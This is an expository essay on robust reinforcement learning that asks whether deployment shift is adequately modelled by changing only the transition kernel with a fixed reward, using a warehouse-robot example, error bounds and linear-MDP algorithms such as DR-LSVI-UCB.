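# Is training-to-deployment shift in reinforcement learning adequately modelled by changing the transitions and keeping the reward fixed?

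## The training environment, the deployment environment and the fixed-reward assumption

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent usually learns in one environment and works in another. For example, engineers train a robot in a simulator and then use it in a building, or a hospital derives a treatment rule from past patients and applies it to future ones. The two environments are never quite alike, and behaviour that did well in the first can fail in the second. Researchers in robust reinforcement learning try to plan for this difference. Much of their theory assumes that the world may respond differently to the agent's actions at deployment, but that the reward for each action in each situation, and the features that describe those situations, stay the same as in training.

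A warehouse robot learns to carry boxes from the shelves to a packing table in a simulator with a dry concrete floor. After delivery, a contractor seals the real floor and makes it slippery, which is a dynamics shift. The owner starts charging for damaged goods, which is a reward shift, and a technician replaces the camera with one that has a different lens, which is a feature shift. The fixed-reward assumption allows only for the dynamics shift.

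### The decision process

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition kernel P, a reward function r, and either a horizon or a discount factor. P(s′|s,a) is the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The reward for taking action a in state s is r(s,a), scaled here to lie between 0 and 1. The horizon H is the number of decisions in an episode. If a task has no natural end, a discount factor γ below 1 shrinks later rewards so that their sum stays finite.

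A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Its value function V(s) gives the total reward that the agent can expect from state s onward if it follows π, and its Q-function Q(s,a) gives the same total when the agent first takes action a and follows π afterwards. The Bellman equation ties the two together. With h for the step number,

Q_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + E[V_{h+1}(s′)], where s′ follows P_h(·|s,a).

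The value of an action, Q, is its immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. To find the best policy, one starts at the last step, picks the action with the highest Q in every state, and works backward. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) derives this recursion and its discounted counterpart.

On a single trip, the robot chooses at the shelf whether to drive fast or slowly. Driving fast earns an immediate 0.3 for the time it saves, and driving slowly earns nothing. The robot then either arrives with its box upright, which earns 0.7, or skids, which earns 0. On the dry floor, it arrives upright 95% of the time at high speed and always at low speed. Driving fast is therefore worth 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.965 and driving slowly is worth 0.7, so training will produce a policy of driving fast. Suppose the sealant cuts the chance of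 arriving upright to 40% at high speed and 95% at low speed. Driving fast is then worth 0.58 and driving slowly is worth 0.665, so the policy from the simulator picks the worse action.

### What can differ at deployment

Training and deployment are then two MDPs, and the assumption is a statement about which of their parts match. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ODRL*, a benchmark for this kind of transfer, write them as

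M_src = (S, A, P_src, r, p₀, γ) and M_tar = (S, A, P_tar, r, p₀, γ),

where S and A are the states and actions and p₀ is the distribution of starting states. Only P carries a subscript. Some of their test tasks are close relatives of the sealed floor: they take a simulated walking robot and multiply every friction coefficient by 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5.

To see what this leaves out, it helps to break one step of interaction into its parts. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, write the joint probability of a state s, an observation o, an action a, a next state s′ and a reward r as a product of five factors:

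p(s,o,a,s′,r) = p(s) · p(o|s) · p(a|s,o) · p(s′|s,a) · p(r|s,a,s′).

| Factor | What it governs | A change in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| p(s) | The state in which an episode begins | The robot starts from a different loading dock |
| p(o\|s) | What the agent observes in a given state | The technician replaces the camera |
| p(a\|s,o) | The action that the policy produces | The same policy runs on a cheaper chip that rounds its numbers |
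| p(s′\|s,a) | The next state | The floor becomes slippery |
| p(r\|s,a,s′) | The reward | The owner charges for damage |

The fixed-reward assumption lets the fourth factor, the transitions, change and holds the other four fixed. The first factor can change independently only at the start of an episode, because the transitions produce every later state. A change to the camera is harder to model than a change to the price list. In a plain MDP the agent sees the state itself, so a researcher who wants to model a new lens has to add an observation factor.

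Engineers also can't always tell from the data which factor changed. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left side of a room with probability 0.7. Later that probability falls to 0.3, but someone has also mirrored the agent's camera, so the right side now looks like the left. The agent still sees "left" 70% of the time when it starts, so its first observations don't reveal that two factors have changed, though its mirrored movements may reveal it once the agent acts. An engineer who attributes a drop in performance to the transitions is therefore often making a modelling decision rather than reading the cause from a log.

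A proof that fixes r(s,a) makes a slightly different assumption from one that fixes r(s,a,s′). The fifth factor lets the reward depend on the next state, whereas r(s,a) does not. In an ordinary MDP this hardly matters, since replacing r(s,a,s′) with its average over next states leaves the optimal policies unchanged. But the average depends on P. If the owner paid the 0.3 speed bonus only for boxes that arrive upright, the average bonus for fast driving would be 0.285 on the dry floor and 0.12 on the slippery one, even though the owner's terms were the same. Grand-Clément (2026) warns in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that for this reason the replacement does not carry over to robust problems in general.

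### The robust objective

A robust MDP replaces the single training kernel with an uncertainty set U, a collection of kernels that the designer considers possible, and scores each policy by its worst value over that set. The goal is

max over π of min over P in U of V(π,P),

with the same r throughout. Grand-Clément describes it as a game in which the designer first commits to a policy and an adversary, "Nature", then picks the kernel that hurts it most. The solution has the highest worst-case return that any policy can secure against the kernels in U.

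For the robot, let U hold two kernels, one for the dry floor and one for the slippery floor. The worst-case return is 0.58 for fast driving and 0.665 for slow driving, so the robust policy drives slowly. If the floor stays dry, it earns 0.7 instead of 0.965. In the theory, U is more often a ball of all kernels within an uncertainty level ρ of the training model, which the literature calls the nominal model. A common measure of distance is total variation (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

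When Nature may choose separately for each state and action, the Bellman equation survives with one alteration:

Q_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + min over P_h(·|s,a) in U_h(s,a) of E[V_{h+1}(s′)].

The reward r is outside the minimum, so it is assumed to be fixed. The worst-case transitions can make the robot skid, but they don't change the reward it receives for skidding.

Worst-case analysis does not require a fixed reward. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) gives Nature two budgets, one for the transitions and one for the rewards. *DR-SAC* (2025) acknowledges that both may differ at deployment but keeps the reward fixed. Assuming that the reward is fixed is also different from assuming that it is known. Chen and colleagues assume that the learner knows the reward r in advance, and so do Liu and Xu (2024) in *Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement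 Learning*, who say they do so for simplicity. Knowing r spares the learner from estimating it during training. The objective contains only one r, so it further assumes that the same r will apply at deployment.

### Linear decision processes

A real warehouse has far too many states to list, let alone visit. The linear MDP is a standard way round this, and many of the robust proofs use it. A feature map φ turns each pair of state and action into a list of d numbers, and the reward and the transition kernel are both linear in those numbers:

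r(s,a) = φ(s,a)·θ and P(·|s,a) = φ(s,a)·μ(·).

Here θ is a list of d weights and μ is a list of d factor distributions over next states. Liu and Xu require the features to be non-negative and sum to one, so each transition is a mixture of the factor distributions, with the features as proportions. The model is linear in θ and μ, but *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) notes that φ itself need not be linear, and that a designer can write it by hand or learn it from data.

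Suppose the robot can also drive at medium speed. At the shelf, let slow driving have features (1, 0), fast driving (0, 1) and medium driving (½, ½). Then θ = (0, 0.3), and on the dry floor the two factor distributions give an upright arrival 100% and 95% of the time, respectively. Without any trial at medium speed, we can therefore calculate that medium driving earns an immediate reward of 0.15 and gives an upright arrival 97.5% of the time.

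Linearity helps learning because φ factors out when the two linear formulas are substituted into the Bellman equation. This gives Q(s,a) = φ(s,a)·w, where each entry of w is the matching entry of θ plus the expected next value under the matching factor distribution. For the robot's first decision, w = (0.7, 0.965), and medium driving is worth their average, 0.8325. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019) show in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that this holds for every policy. An algorithm can then estimate d numbers per step instead of one for every state-action pair, and their bound on the reward lost while learning does not depend on the number of states. The ordinary table of states and actions is the special case in which each pair has its own feature.

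In this notation, the slippery floor changes μ and the owner's charge changes θ. The new camera changes φ, or at least the φ that the robot computes from its images. In robust theory for linear MDPs, μ varies while θ and φ stay fixed. The variation is usually confined to a d-rectangular set, which perturbs each factor distribution independently. Liu and Xu set up their problem this way, as do Gu, He and colleagues (2025) in *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation*. Since φ multiplies both θ and μ, changing the true features would generally change both the rewards and the transitions.

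### What "adequate" can mean

Whether changing only the transition kernel P models deployment adequately depends on what the model is for. As a description of deployment, it is adequate if nothing but P changed. As a way to find a policy, it is adequate if the policy performs well after the change. As the basis for a worst-case guarantee, it is adequate if the guarantee still holds in deployment.

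These can differ even in the toy warehouse. Suppose the floor stays dry and the owner starts charging for damage. Fast driving jolts the goods, which wipes out its bonus of 0.3, and even upright boxes arrive with the odd dent, which lowers the reward for arrival from 0.7 to 0.6. The robust model describes this shift wrongly, because P has not changed. Its policy of driving slowly is still the best available, earning 0.6 compared with 0.57 for driving fast. But its guarantee fails, because 0.6 is below the guaranteed minimum of 0.665.

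Suppose instead that the owner charges nothing, but somebody spills oil, and the robot arrives upright only 60% of the time even when it drives slowly. Only the kernel has changed, as in the model, but the oily floor was not in U, and the robot earns 0.42.

A theorem about the worst case over U establishes what the guarantee covers, but not whether real deployments fall inside U. A good score in an experiment is evidence about performance under the kind of change the experimenters made. Wibowo and colleagues emphasize that robustness to one factor does not establish robustness to another, so a claim of robustness should name the factors it is based on.

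The phrase "distribution shift" is also used in reinforcement learning when neither the environment nor the agent's perception of it changes. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed log of past behaviour, and the policy it learns may reach states or take actions that are rare in that log. Suppose the robot learns from the records of human drivers who took the fast option on one trip in a hundred. The best policy takes it every time. The floor, the prices and the camera are unchanged, but the data contain little evidence about the results of taking the fast option.

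Chen and colleagues measure this mismatch by comparing how often the best policy visits each state-action pair with how often the pair appears in the log, and taking the largest ratio. If the drivers and the policy reach the shelf equally often, the ratio for fast driving there is 100. In the simplest case, a single decision with no later states, they show that a method that penalises rarely tried actions needs a number of records roughly proportional to that ratio. More records of fast driving would therefore fill this gap in the robot's data, but the robot could not learn how the sealed floor behaves from any number of records from the dry one.

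## Why researchers hold the reward fixed, and what error bounds say about it

Researchers who keep the reward fixed in a robust method tend to explain the choice in a sentence or a footnote. Some say that the designer already knows the reward, and others that uncertainty about it would be easy to add, but both are reasons of convenience. A better defence, which a short calculation can test, would be that mistakes about the transitions do more harm at deployment than mistakes about the reward, because they compound from one step to the next.

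### The reasons researchers give

In many tasks the designer writes the reward function. A warehouse owner, for example, can look up the charge for a late box but has to measure how slippery the floor is. Theorists who study non-robust learning often assume the reward is known. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) describes a standard procedure that takes the reward function as an input instead of estimating it. The procedure samples the next state many times for every state-action pair, estimates the transition kernel from the frequencies, and computes the best policy for the estimated model.

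With only one environment, this simplification makes little difference, because rewards are easier to learn than transitions. For S states and A actions, the reward function has S × A entries and the transition kernel has S × S × A. A small warehouse with 1,000 states and 3 actions has 3,000 rewards and 3 million transition probabilities. The rewards are also deterministic in this setting, so one visit to a state-action pair would reveal its reward exactly, while estimating its transition probabilities would take many visits.

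Liu and Xu use the same convention in robust online learning. Another of their papers, *Minimax Optimal and Computationally Efficient Algorithms for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), deals with learning from a fixed log. In it, they assume for simplicity that the reward is deterministic, and the log records it at every step.

Knowing the reward also gives engineers a way to respond when it changes. Chi and colleagues point out that engineers can reuse a learned model for new tasks without returning to the original data. If the owner announces a charge for damaged goods, the engineers can keep their estimated kernel, put in the new reward and compute a new policy. They can't do this when the floor changes. This approach handles an announced change in the reward well without robust methods, but it doesn't help when the change is unannounced or nobody can yet write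 it as a formula.

Several papers claim that reward uncertainty would be easy to add. *DR-SAC* leaves it out, saying that the analysis and algorithm would be similar. Chen and colleagues say that their framework could include it but that they omit it for simplicity. Grand-Clément calls uncertain rewards "somewhat easier" than uncertain transitions, at least for the main results, because the expected return of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities.

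Suppose the robot earns a reward r if it crosses three aisles without skidding, and it crosses each one safely with probability p. Its expected return is p³r. If p and r both start at 1, cutting r to 0.9 lowers the return to 0.9, while cutting p to 0.9 lowers it to 0.729. Because the return is linear in the reward, the worst case is easier to compute when only the reward is uncertain. If the designer can list the possible reward functions, linear programming, a routine optimization method, finds the best robust policy. For an arbitrary set of transition kernels, Grand-Clément shows that even finding the worst-case return of one given policy can be NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. He compares uncertain rewards alone with uncertain transitions alone, and the two together can be harder than either.

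It is odd to leave reward changes out of a guarantee because they are easy to add. Knowing that the extension exists may reassure a theorist, but an engineer who runs the published algorithm gets a policy optimized for a single reward function.

Chen and colleagues add that the kernel is the "primary technical challenge", and their results support this. The robust Bellman equation contains a search for the worst distribution over next states, so an error in the estimated kernel passes through an optimization before it affects the value. How much this matters depends on how the designer measures distance between kernels. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an uncertainty level of 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, their formulas imply that a robust learner using TV distance needs about a tenth as many samples as an ordinary learner. One using the χ² divergence, which averages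 the squared relative difference between two distributions, needs at least ten times as many as an ordinary learner.

That is a good reason for a mathematician to study transition kernels, but it is not evidence that they are what changes in practice. Chen and colleagues themselves argue for robust learning partly because small changes in task objectives can cause failures.

Off-dynamics learning, the kind of transfer that *ODRL* tests, assumes by definition that the source and target environments share a reward. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Yang and Xu, 2026) studies an agent with many records from a source environment and a few from the target environment where it will work. The method groups records by the state they lead to, estimates how much the two environments' dynamics differ within each group, and keeps more source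 records from the groups where they differ less. Each source record it keeps includes the source reward, so if the target rewarded the same action differently, the method could keep a record because its transition seemed to match the target and then learn from the wrong reward.

Their performance guarantee has separate terms for the error of the offline algorithm, the mismatch in transitions and the effect of filtering the data. A change in reward would require another term. But the target records in this setting include rewards, so an engineer could at least compare those rewards with the source rewards for similar states and actions before assuming that the reward is fixed.

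### The history of the assumption

Grand-Clément traces robust MDPs to Satia and Lave (1973) and describes the field as active since the mid-2000s. Two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui, gave the field much of its present form, and *DR-SAC* credits them with introducing the robust MDP. Liu and Xu cite all three works for the idea of placing the uncertainty in the transition kernel.

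Chen and colleagues still rely on several results from the 2005 papers. When the worst-case transitions are chosen separately for each state and action, a single deterministic policy is best from every starting state, and repeatedly applying the robust Bellman equation converges quickly to the right values. Iyengar also showed how to replace the search over all distributions near the nominal one with a search over a single number. Researchers who put the uncertainty in the transition kernel can use these results unchanged, which may be partly why the convention of fixing the reward has lasted.

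### How errors add up over an episode

To test whether transition errors compound, fix a policy and compare its value in training with its value in deployment. Suppose that the reward for any state and action differs by at most ε_r between the two environments, and that the next-state distributions differ by at most ε_P in TV distance. Let D_h be the largest difference, over all states, between the policy's two values from step h to the end of the episode. Then

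D_h ≤ ε_r + ε_P(H − h) + D_{h+1}, with D_{H+1} = 0.

The first term is the difference in the immediate reward. The second is the difference in value from landing in a different state. A TV distance of ε_P means that at most a share ε_P of the probability moves from some states to others. At worst, it moves from the best next state to the worst one. Their values differ by at most H − h, because H − h steps remain and each gives a reward between 0 and 1. The last term carries forward the differences from later steps.

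Adding up the inequality from the last step back to the first gives

D_1 ≤ Hε_r + ε_P H(H − 1)/2.

A reward error therefore changes the return by at most its own size at each step, so the bound on its total effect grows in proportion to the horizon. A transition error at an early step can affect every later step, so its bound grows with the square of the horizon. In problems with a discount factor instead of a horizon, the same argument gives bounds of ε_r/(1 − γ) for the reward and γε_P/(1 − γ)² for the transitions.

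The table sets both errors to 0.1. Its last column gives the loss in a simple example in which only the transitions change.

| Horizon H | Largest possible value | Reward bound | Transition bound | Loss in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 495 | 90 |

The transition bound of 495 is vacuous, since a policy whose value lies between 0 and 100 cannot lose more than 100. But the effect of a transition change does compound over an episode. In the example, the agent earns 1 at every step of training. In deployment, each step has a 10% chance of sending it to a fail state, which it cannot leave and where it earns nothing. The chance that it is still earning at step h is 0.9 to the power h − 1, so its expected total reward is about 6.5 over 10 steps and about 10 over 100 steps, a loss of about 3.5 and 90 respectively. If the transitions stayed the same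 and the reward fell by 0.1 at every step, it would lose 1 over 10 steps and 10 over 100.

The example is severe because the agent never recovers. Suppose instead that the warehouse robot skids, loses the 0.7 for that box and starts its next trip as usual. On the sealed floor, the robot arrives upright on 40% of fast trips instead of 95%, so the probability of a skid rises by 0.55. The robot therefore loses an additional 0.55 × 0.7 = 0.385 per trip on average, or 38.5 over 100 trips. This loss grows in proportion to the number of trips, just as a loss from a reward error would. Transition errors compound when their consequences last, as when a robot breaks down or a patient suffers permanent harm.

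These bounds apply to the value of a single policy. The best policy from training can fall short of the best policy in deployment by at most twice the bound, since the change may lower the value of the first and raise the value of the second. There is no shortfall if, for example, the reward falls by 0.1 for every action in every state, because each policy then loses exactly Hε_r over a fixed horizon and their ranking stays the same.

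### Comparing a reward change with a probability change

The calculation supports focusing on transitions only when the two errors are numerically equal, but a reward error of 0.1 and a TV error of 0.1 in the transition probabilities are not comparable amounts of change in the world. With a horizon of 10, a TV error of 0.1 gives the same bound as a reward error of 0.45. If an owner stops rewarding speed and starts rewarding undamaged goods, some rewards could easily change by more than 0.45.

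The size of a reward error also depends on how rewards are scaled. Theorists divide all rewards by the largest possible one so that they lie between 0 and 1. If an ordinary delivery earns £1 and the largest possible payment is £100, an error of 0.1 is £10, ten times the value of a delivery. If the largest payment is £2, the same error is 20 pence. A TV distance does not depend on the reward scale, but it also does not reflect how far apart two outcomes are. Suppose a command moves the robot exactly 1 metre in the simulator and exactly 1.01 metres in the building. The two next-state distributions have no outcome in common, so their TV distance is 1, the largest possible, even though the robot is only a centimetre out of place.

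An engineer therefore cannot tell from the bounds whether a particular deployment is at greater risk from changes in its transitions or in its reward. To judge that, the engineer needs to estimate how much each is likely to change and how long the consequences last.

### The rational risk gap

Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, avoid the centimetre problem by using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. For the two robots, this distance is one centimetre. They also derive a bound in which the reward term grows with the square of the horizon, which seems at first to contradict the calculation above.

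Their bound is for a different quantity, the rational risk gap. At each step they use the optimal Q-function to compare the agent's action with the best one available, and they add up the shortfalls over the episode. The gap is the difference between the expected total in deployment and the average total over the training episodes. Their main bound has terms for changes in the transitions and in the starting states, and for the limits of learning from finite data. If the reward can also change by up to φ for any state and action, they add a term of H(H + 1)φ. This φ is a single number, unrelated to the feature map φ(s,a).

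For φ = 0.1, the extra term is 11 with a horizon of 10 and 1,010 with a horizon of 100, whereas the bounds on ordinary value were 1 and 10. The extra term grows roughly with the square of the horizon because the proof adds up a bound for every step. At step h, the reward change alters the optimal Q-function by at most (H − h + 1)φ, which at the first step is Hφ, the same linear bound as before. Qian and colleagues sum this over all the steps to get H(H + 1)φ/2, then double it because each shortfall is a difference between two Q-values.

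In a ten-step episode, the reward at step 10 is part of the Q-function at every step from 1 to 10, so the sum counts it ten times, while the ordinary return counts it once. The largest possible total shortfall grows in the same way, from 55 with a horizon of 10 to 5,050 with a horizon of 100. The reward term is a fifth of that maximum in both cases, so a longer horizon does not make the reward error worse relative to the maximum.

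The transition term in their bound is 2H²L_s(L_p + 1) times the Wasserstein distance between the kernels. L_s limits how sharply the value can differ between nearby states, and L_p limits how quickly a change in the kernel spreads to the states that the agent visits. Because L_s can depend on the horizon H, the term can grow faster than H². In the fail-state example, the working state is worth H at the start of training and the fail state is worth nothing, so L_s has to grow at least in proportion to H, and the whole term grows as H³. The transition term therefore outgrows the reward term by a factor of H, as in the bound on ordinary value.

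Qian and colleagues tested the effect of changing the transitions in two small grid tasks, Taxi and Cliff Walking. During training, the environment replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one at rates from 0% to 70%, and in deployment it left the agent's actions alone. The gap widened as the rate rose. These experiments support the theory's transition term, but they do not test the reward term because they varied only the transitions.

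## How the assumption is used in proofs about linear decision processes

Liu and Xu gave the first efficient algorithm with a performance guarantee for robust online learning in linear MDPs. "Online" means that the agent learns by acting in the training environment, here for K episodes, rather than from a fixed log. Their proof turns a question about transition kernels that the agent has never experienced into a regression on training data. Later papers reuse much of this argument, which relies on the fixed reward at several steps.

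### The d-rectangular set

Liu and Xu start from a linear MDP in which each transition distribution at step h is a mixture of d factor distributions, μ_{h,1} to μ_{h,d}, weighted by the features φ_i(s,a). The agent knows φ and θ but has to learn about μ.

The uncertainty set lets Nature replace each factor distribution with any other distribution within TV distance ρ:

U_h(s,a) = { Σ_i φ_i(s,a) μ_i : TV(μ_i, μ⁰_{h,i}) ≤ ρ for every i },

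where μ⁰ is the training version. The set is d-rectangular because Nature's choice for one factor does not restrict its choice for another. But all state-action pairs share the same d factors. Medium driving, for example, mixes the factors for slow and fast driving equally, so if Nature makes fast driving skid more often, medium driving also skids more often, by half as much. The mixing proportions themselves never change.

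A single ρ for all factors can fit a real change badly. The sealant lowered the chance of an upright arrival from 95% to 40% at high speed and from 100% to 95% at low speed, which are TV distances of 0.55 and 0.05. A common ρ must be at least 0.55 to include the sealed floor, but the set then also includes a floor on which slow driving succeeds only 45% of the time. The worst case is 0.315 for slow driving and 0.58 for fast driving, so the robust policy drives fast, although driving slowly is better on the real sealed floor.

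Liu and Xu's algorithm also allows a separate uncertainty level for each factor, with the same guarantee. With levels of 0.05 and 0.55, the worst cases are 0.665 and 0.58, and the robust policy drives slowly. But the designer would need to know in advance that fast driving is more sensitive to the floor.

### The worst-case mean

Liu and Xu prove that the robust Bellman equation holds for d-rectangular sets and that some deterministic policy is optimal. Earlier papers had used both facts without proof.

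The minimum in this equation ranges over infinitely many distributions. A dual formula, of the kind that Iyengar derived, replaces it with a search over a single number α. For one factor distribution μ⁰, the lowest mean of V within TV distance ρ equals

max over α of { E[min(V,α)] − ρ(α − min over s of min(V(s),α)) },

where the expectation is under μ⁰. The inner minimum requires the lowest value of any state, which is hard to find when there are too many states to list. Liu and Xu remove it by assuming that the MDP has a fail state. An agent there earns nothing for the rest of the episode, and no reward is negative, so no state can be worth less. The formula then shrinks to

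max over α in [0,H] of { E[min(V,α)] − ρα }.

Suppose the next state is worth 4 or 8 with probability one half each, and ρ = 0.1. For α between 4 and 8, the expression is 2 + 0.5α − 0.1α, which rises to 5.2 at α = 8. Above 8 it falls, because min(V,α) stops growing while ρα keeps rising. The worst-case mean is therefore 5.2, compared with an ordinary mean of 6. Moving 0.1 of probability from the state worth 8 to the fail state gives the same result directly, since 0.5 × 4 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.2.

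In general, α is the value above which Nature takes probability away. If ρ were 0.6, Nature would remove all 0.5 of the probability on the state worth 8 and another 0.1 from the state worth 4. The best α would be 4, and the worst-case mean would be 1.6. In both cases, the formula uses only an expectation under the training distribution, so the agent can estimate the worst-case mean without visiting any other environment.

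Liu and Xu argue that fail states are natural, since robots collapse and patients die, and Gu and colleagues give the example of a car crash. Adding a fail state to a linear MDP takes one extra feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. This preserves the algebra but can change the problem. Without a fail state, if the worst state in the example were worth 4, Nature could only move probability from value 8 to value 4, and the worst-case mean would be 5.6. A designer who adds a fail state for convenience is asking for protection against a permanent breakdown at every step.

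### Why the robust Q-function is linear

Each transition is a mixture of factor distributions, so the robust Bellman equation becomes

Q_h(s,a) = φ(s,a)·θ_h + Σ_i φ_i(s,a) × (worst-case mean of V_{h+1} under factor i) = φ(s,a)·(θ_h + ν_h),

where ν_{h,i} = max over α of { E[min(V_{h+1},α)] − ρα }, with the expectation under μ⁰_{h,i}.

This step uses both parts of the set-up. The minimum of the sum equals the sum of the minimums only because Nature can choose each factor independently. The weight φ_i can come outside the minimum only because it is nonnegative, since a negative weight would turn the minimum into a maximum.

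For the warehouse robot, let ρ = 0.1 on the dry floor and let a skid be the fail state for that trip. In the worst case, the chance of arriving upright falls from 100% to 90% for slow driving and from 95% to 85% for fast driving. The reward for arriving upright is 0.7, so ν = (0.63, 0.595). Adding θ = (0, 0.3) gives worst-case values of 0.63 for slow driving and 0.895 for fast driving. The value for medium driving is again their average, 0.7625.

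Since the agent knows φ and θ, it only has to estimate ν. For any fixed α, linearity of the training transitions gives

E[min(V_{h+1}(s′),α) | s,a] = φ(s,a)·z(α),

where z_i(α) is the mean of min(V_{h+1},α) under factor i. The agent can therefore take the next states that it saw in training, cut their estimated values off at α, and regress the results on the features. Liu and Xu use ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. For each factor, the agent then picks the α that maximizes z_i(α) − ρα. The best α generally differs between factors, so this takes d regressions per step, where an ordinary linear learner needs one.

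Their algorithm, DR-LSVI-UCB, repeats this before every training episode, working backward from the last step. To encourage exploration, it adds a bonus to actions whose factors are rare in its data, and it sets the Q-function to zero in the fail state. It then runs one episode in the training environment, choosing the action with the highest estimated Q at each step, and adds the new transitions to its data.

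### Why other distances cause trouble

The TV formula leaves the regression estimate almost untouched: if the estimate of z_i(α) is off by at most 0.00001 for every α, ν_i is off by at most 0.00001. Sets based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two distributions, lack this property. Their dual formula is

max over α of { −α log E[exp(−V/α)] − αρ }.

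An agent can regress exp(−V/α) on the features, but it must then take the logarithm of the result to recover V. If V is 10 and α is 1, the correct regression output is exp(−10), or about 0.000045. An estimate that is too high by 0.00001 then leads to an error of about 0.2 in the value, which is about 20,000 times as large.

Liu and Xu calculate that the logarithm could amplify an error by a factor of order e^H at one step, and that the bound could grow to order e^(H²) over the whole backward recursion. For the χ² formula, which contains the square root of a variance, they estimate an amplification of order H at one step and H^H over the recursion.

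These figures apply to one way of learning and analysing the problem, and they do not prove that KL or χ² sets are inherently hard. The e^H factor appears in an earlier KL bound by Ma and colleagues (2022), and Liu and Xu have since reported flaws in the proofs behind it. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) obtain sample requirements for both distances that grow only polynomially with the horizon. Their algorithm fits the dual variables as functions of the state and action instead of taking the logarithm of a regression estimate. But they assume that the loss used to fit those functions stays below a fixed bound, and the algorithm's regret grows with that bound, so some of the difficulty may remain in the bound.

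### Online guarantees

The guarantees are about average suboptimality, which is the worst-case value of the best robust policy minus the worst-case value of the policy the agent used, averaged over the K training episodes. Both values are computed with the training reward.

Two later algorithms build on DR-LSVI-UCB. *Upper and Lower Bounds for Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and Xu, 2024) introduces We-DRIVE-U, which gives less weight to observations with a noisy next-step value. DR-RPO (Gu and colleagues, October 2025) uses a softer update instead of choosing the single best action. The table compares their bounds with that of LSVI-UCB, the non-robust algorithm of Jin and colleagues, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

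| Algorithm | Robust to transitions? | Bound on the average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| LSVI-UCB | No | d^1.5 H² / √K |
| DR-LSVI-UCB | Yes | d² H² / √K |
| DR-RPO | Yes | d² H² / √K |
| We-DRIVE-U | Yes | d H min(1/ρ, H) / √K |

Like the LSVI-UCB bound, the robust bounds do not depend on the number of states. For the same accuracy, the DR-LSVI-UCB bound requires d times as many episodes as the LSVI-UCB bound. Liu and Xu attribute this extra factor to the d separate regressions.

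Unlike the LSVI-UCB bound, the three robust bounds also require a condition on the features. At every step and under every policy, all eigenvalues of E[φφᵀ] must be at least some κ > 0, which means the agent's features must cover every direction. The largest possible κ is 1/d, and the table assumes a value of that order. The DR-LSVI-UCB bound grows in proportion to 1/κ.

The warehouse robot violates this condition, because if it always drives slowly, its features at the shelf are always (1, 0) and κ is zero. Liu and Xu avoid the condition when every state-action pair has its own feature, and in that case their bound matches LSVI-UCB's. For other features, having to learn about each factor separately is a real difficulty. Suppose the robot always drives at medium speed and finds that the next state is worth 4 half the time and 8 half the time. Both factors may produce this even split, or one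 may always lead to 4 and the other always to 8. An ordinary learner can ignore the difference, because the mean is 6 either way. With ρ = 0.1, the worst-case mean is 5.2 if the factors are alike but 5.4 if they differ, since the separate worst cases are then 3.6 and 7.2. A robust learner therefore has to tell the factors apart even if its policy always mixes them in the same proportions.

Liu and colleagues say their proof needs the condition because a standard lemma for adding up estimation errors no longer applies. They leave open whether a different proof could relax the condition. For the linear case with TV distance, Ghosh and colleagues derive a bound of d H² min(1/ρ, H)/√K without the condition. This bound is H times the We-DRIVE-U bound and relies instead on the assumption that deployment never leads to a next state that was impossible in training.

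### How the uncertainty level affects learning

The factor min(1/ρ, H) in the We-DRIVE-U bound comes from a property that Liu and colleagues call range shrinkage. Let R_h be the gap between the highest and lowest robust values at step h. Nature can move a share ρ of the probability to the lowest-valued next state, so at most a share 1 − ρ of the later gap survives:

R_h ≤ 1 + (1 − ρ)R_{h+1}.

The 1 in the inequality is the largest possible difference in immediate reward. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives R_h ≤ 1/ρ for any episode length. With ρ = 0.1 and a horizon of 100, robust values span at most 10 instead of 100. Similarly, the agent with a 10% risk of entering the fail state at each step earned only about 10 over 100 steps, so the total rewards of its policies can differ less.

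When the uncertainty level ρ is fixed and fairly large, the We-DRIVE-U bound is smaller than the best guarantee any algorithm can achieve for ordinary linear MDPs. Divided by the range of possible values, however, the bound is dH/√K for every ρ, so the smaller bound does not mean that robust learning is easier in every sense.

The bound in the table also assumes that d is at least H and that K is extremely large. The full bound contains another term, d¹⁵H¹³/K. For d = H = 10 and ρ = 0.1, and without constants and logarithmic factors, that term is larger than the main one until K reaches about 10⁵⁰. The real error may be far smaller than the bound, but we can conclude little about any feasible training run from the improved rate alone. A more practical advantage is that We-DRIVE-U changes its policy at most about dH log(1 + H²K) times, while DR-LSVI-UCB may change it in every episode.

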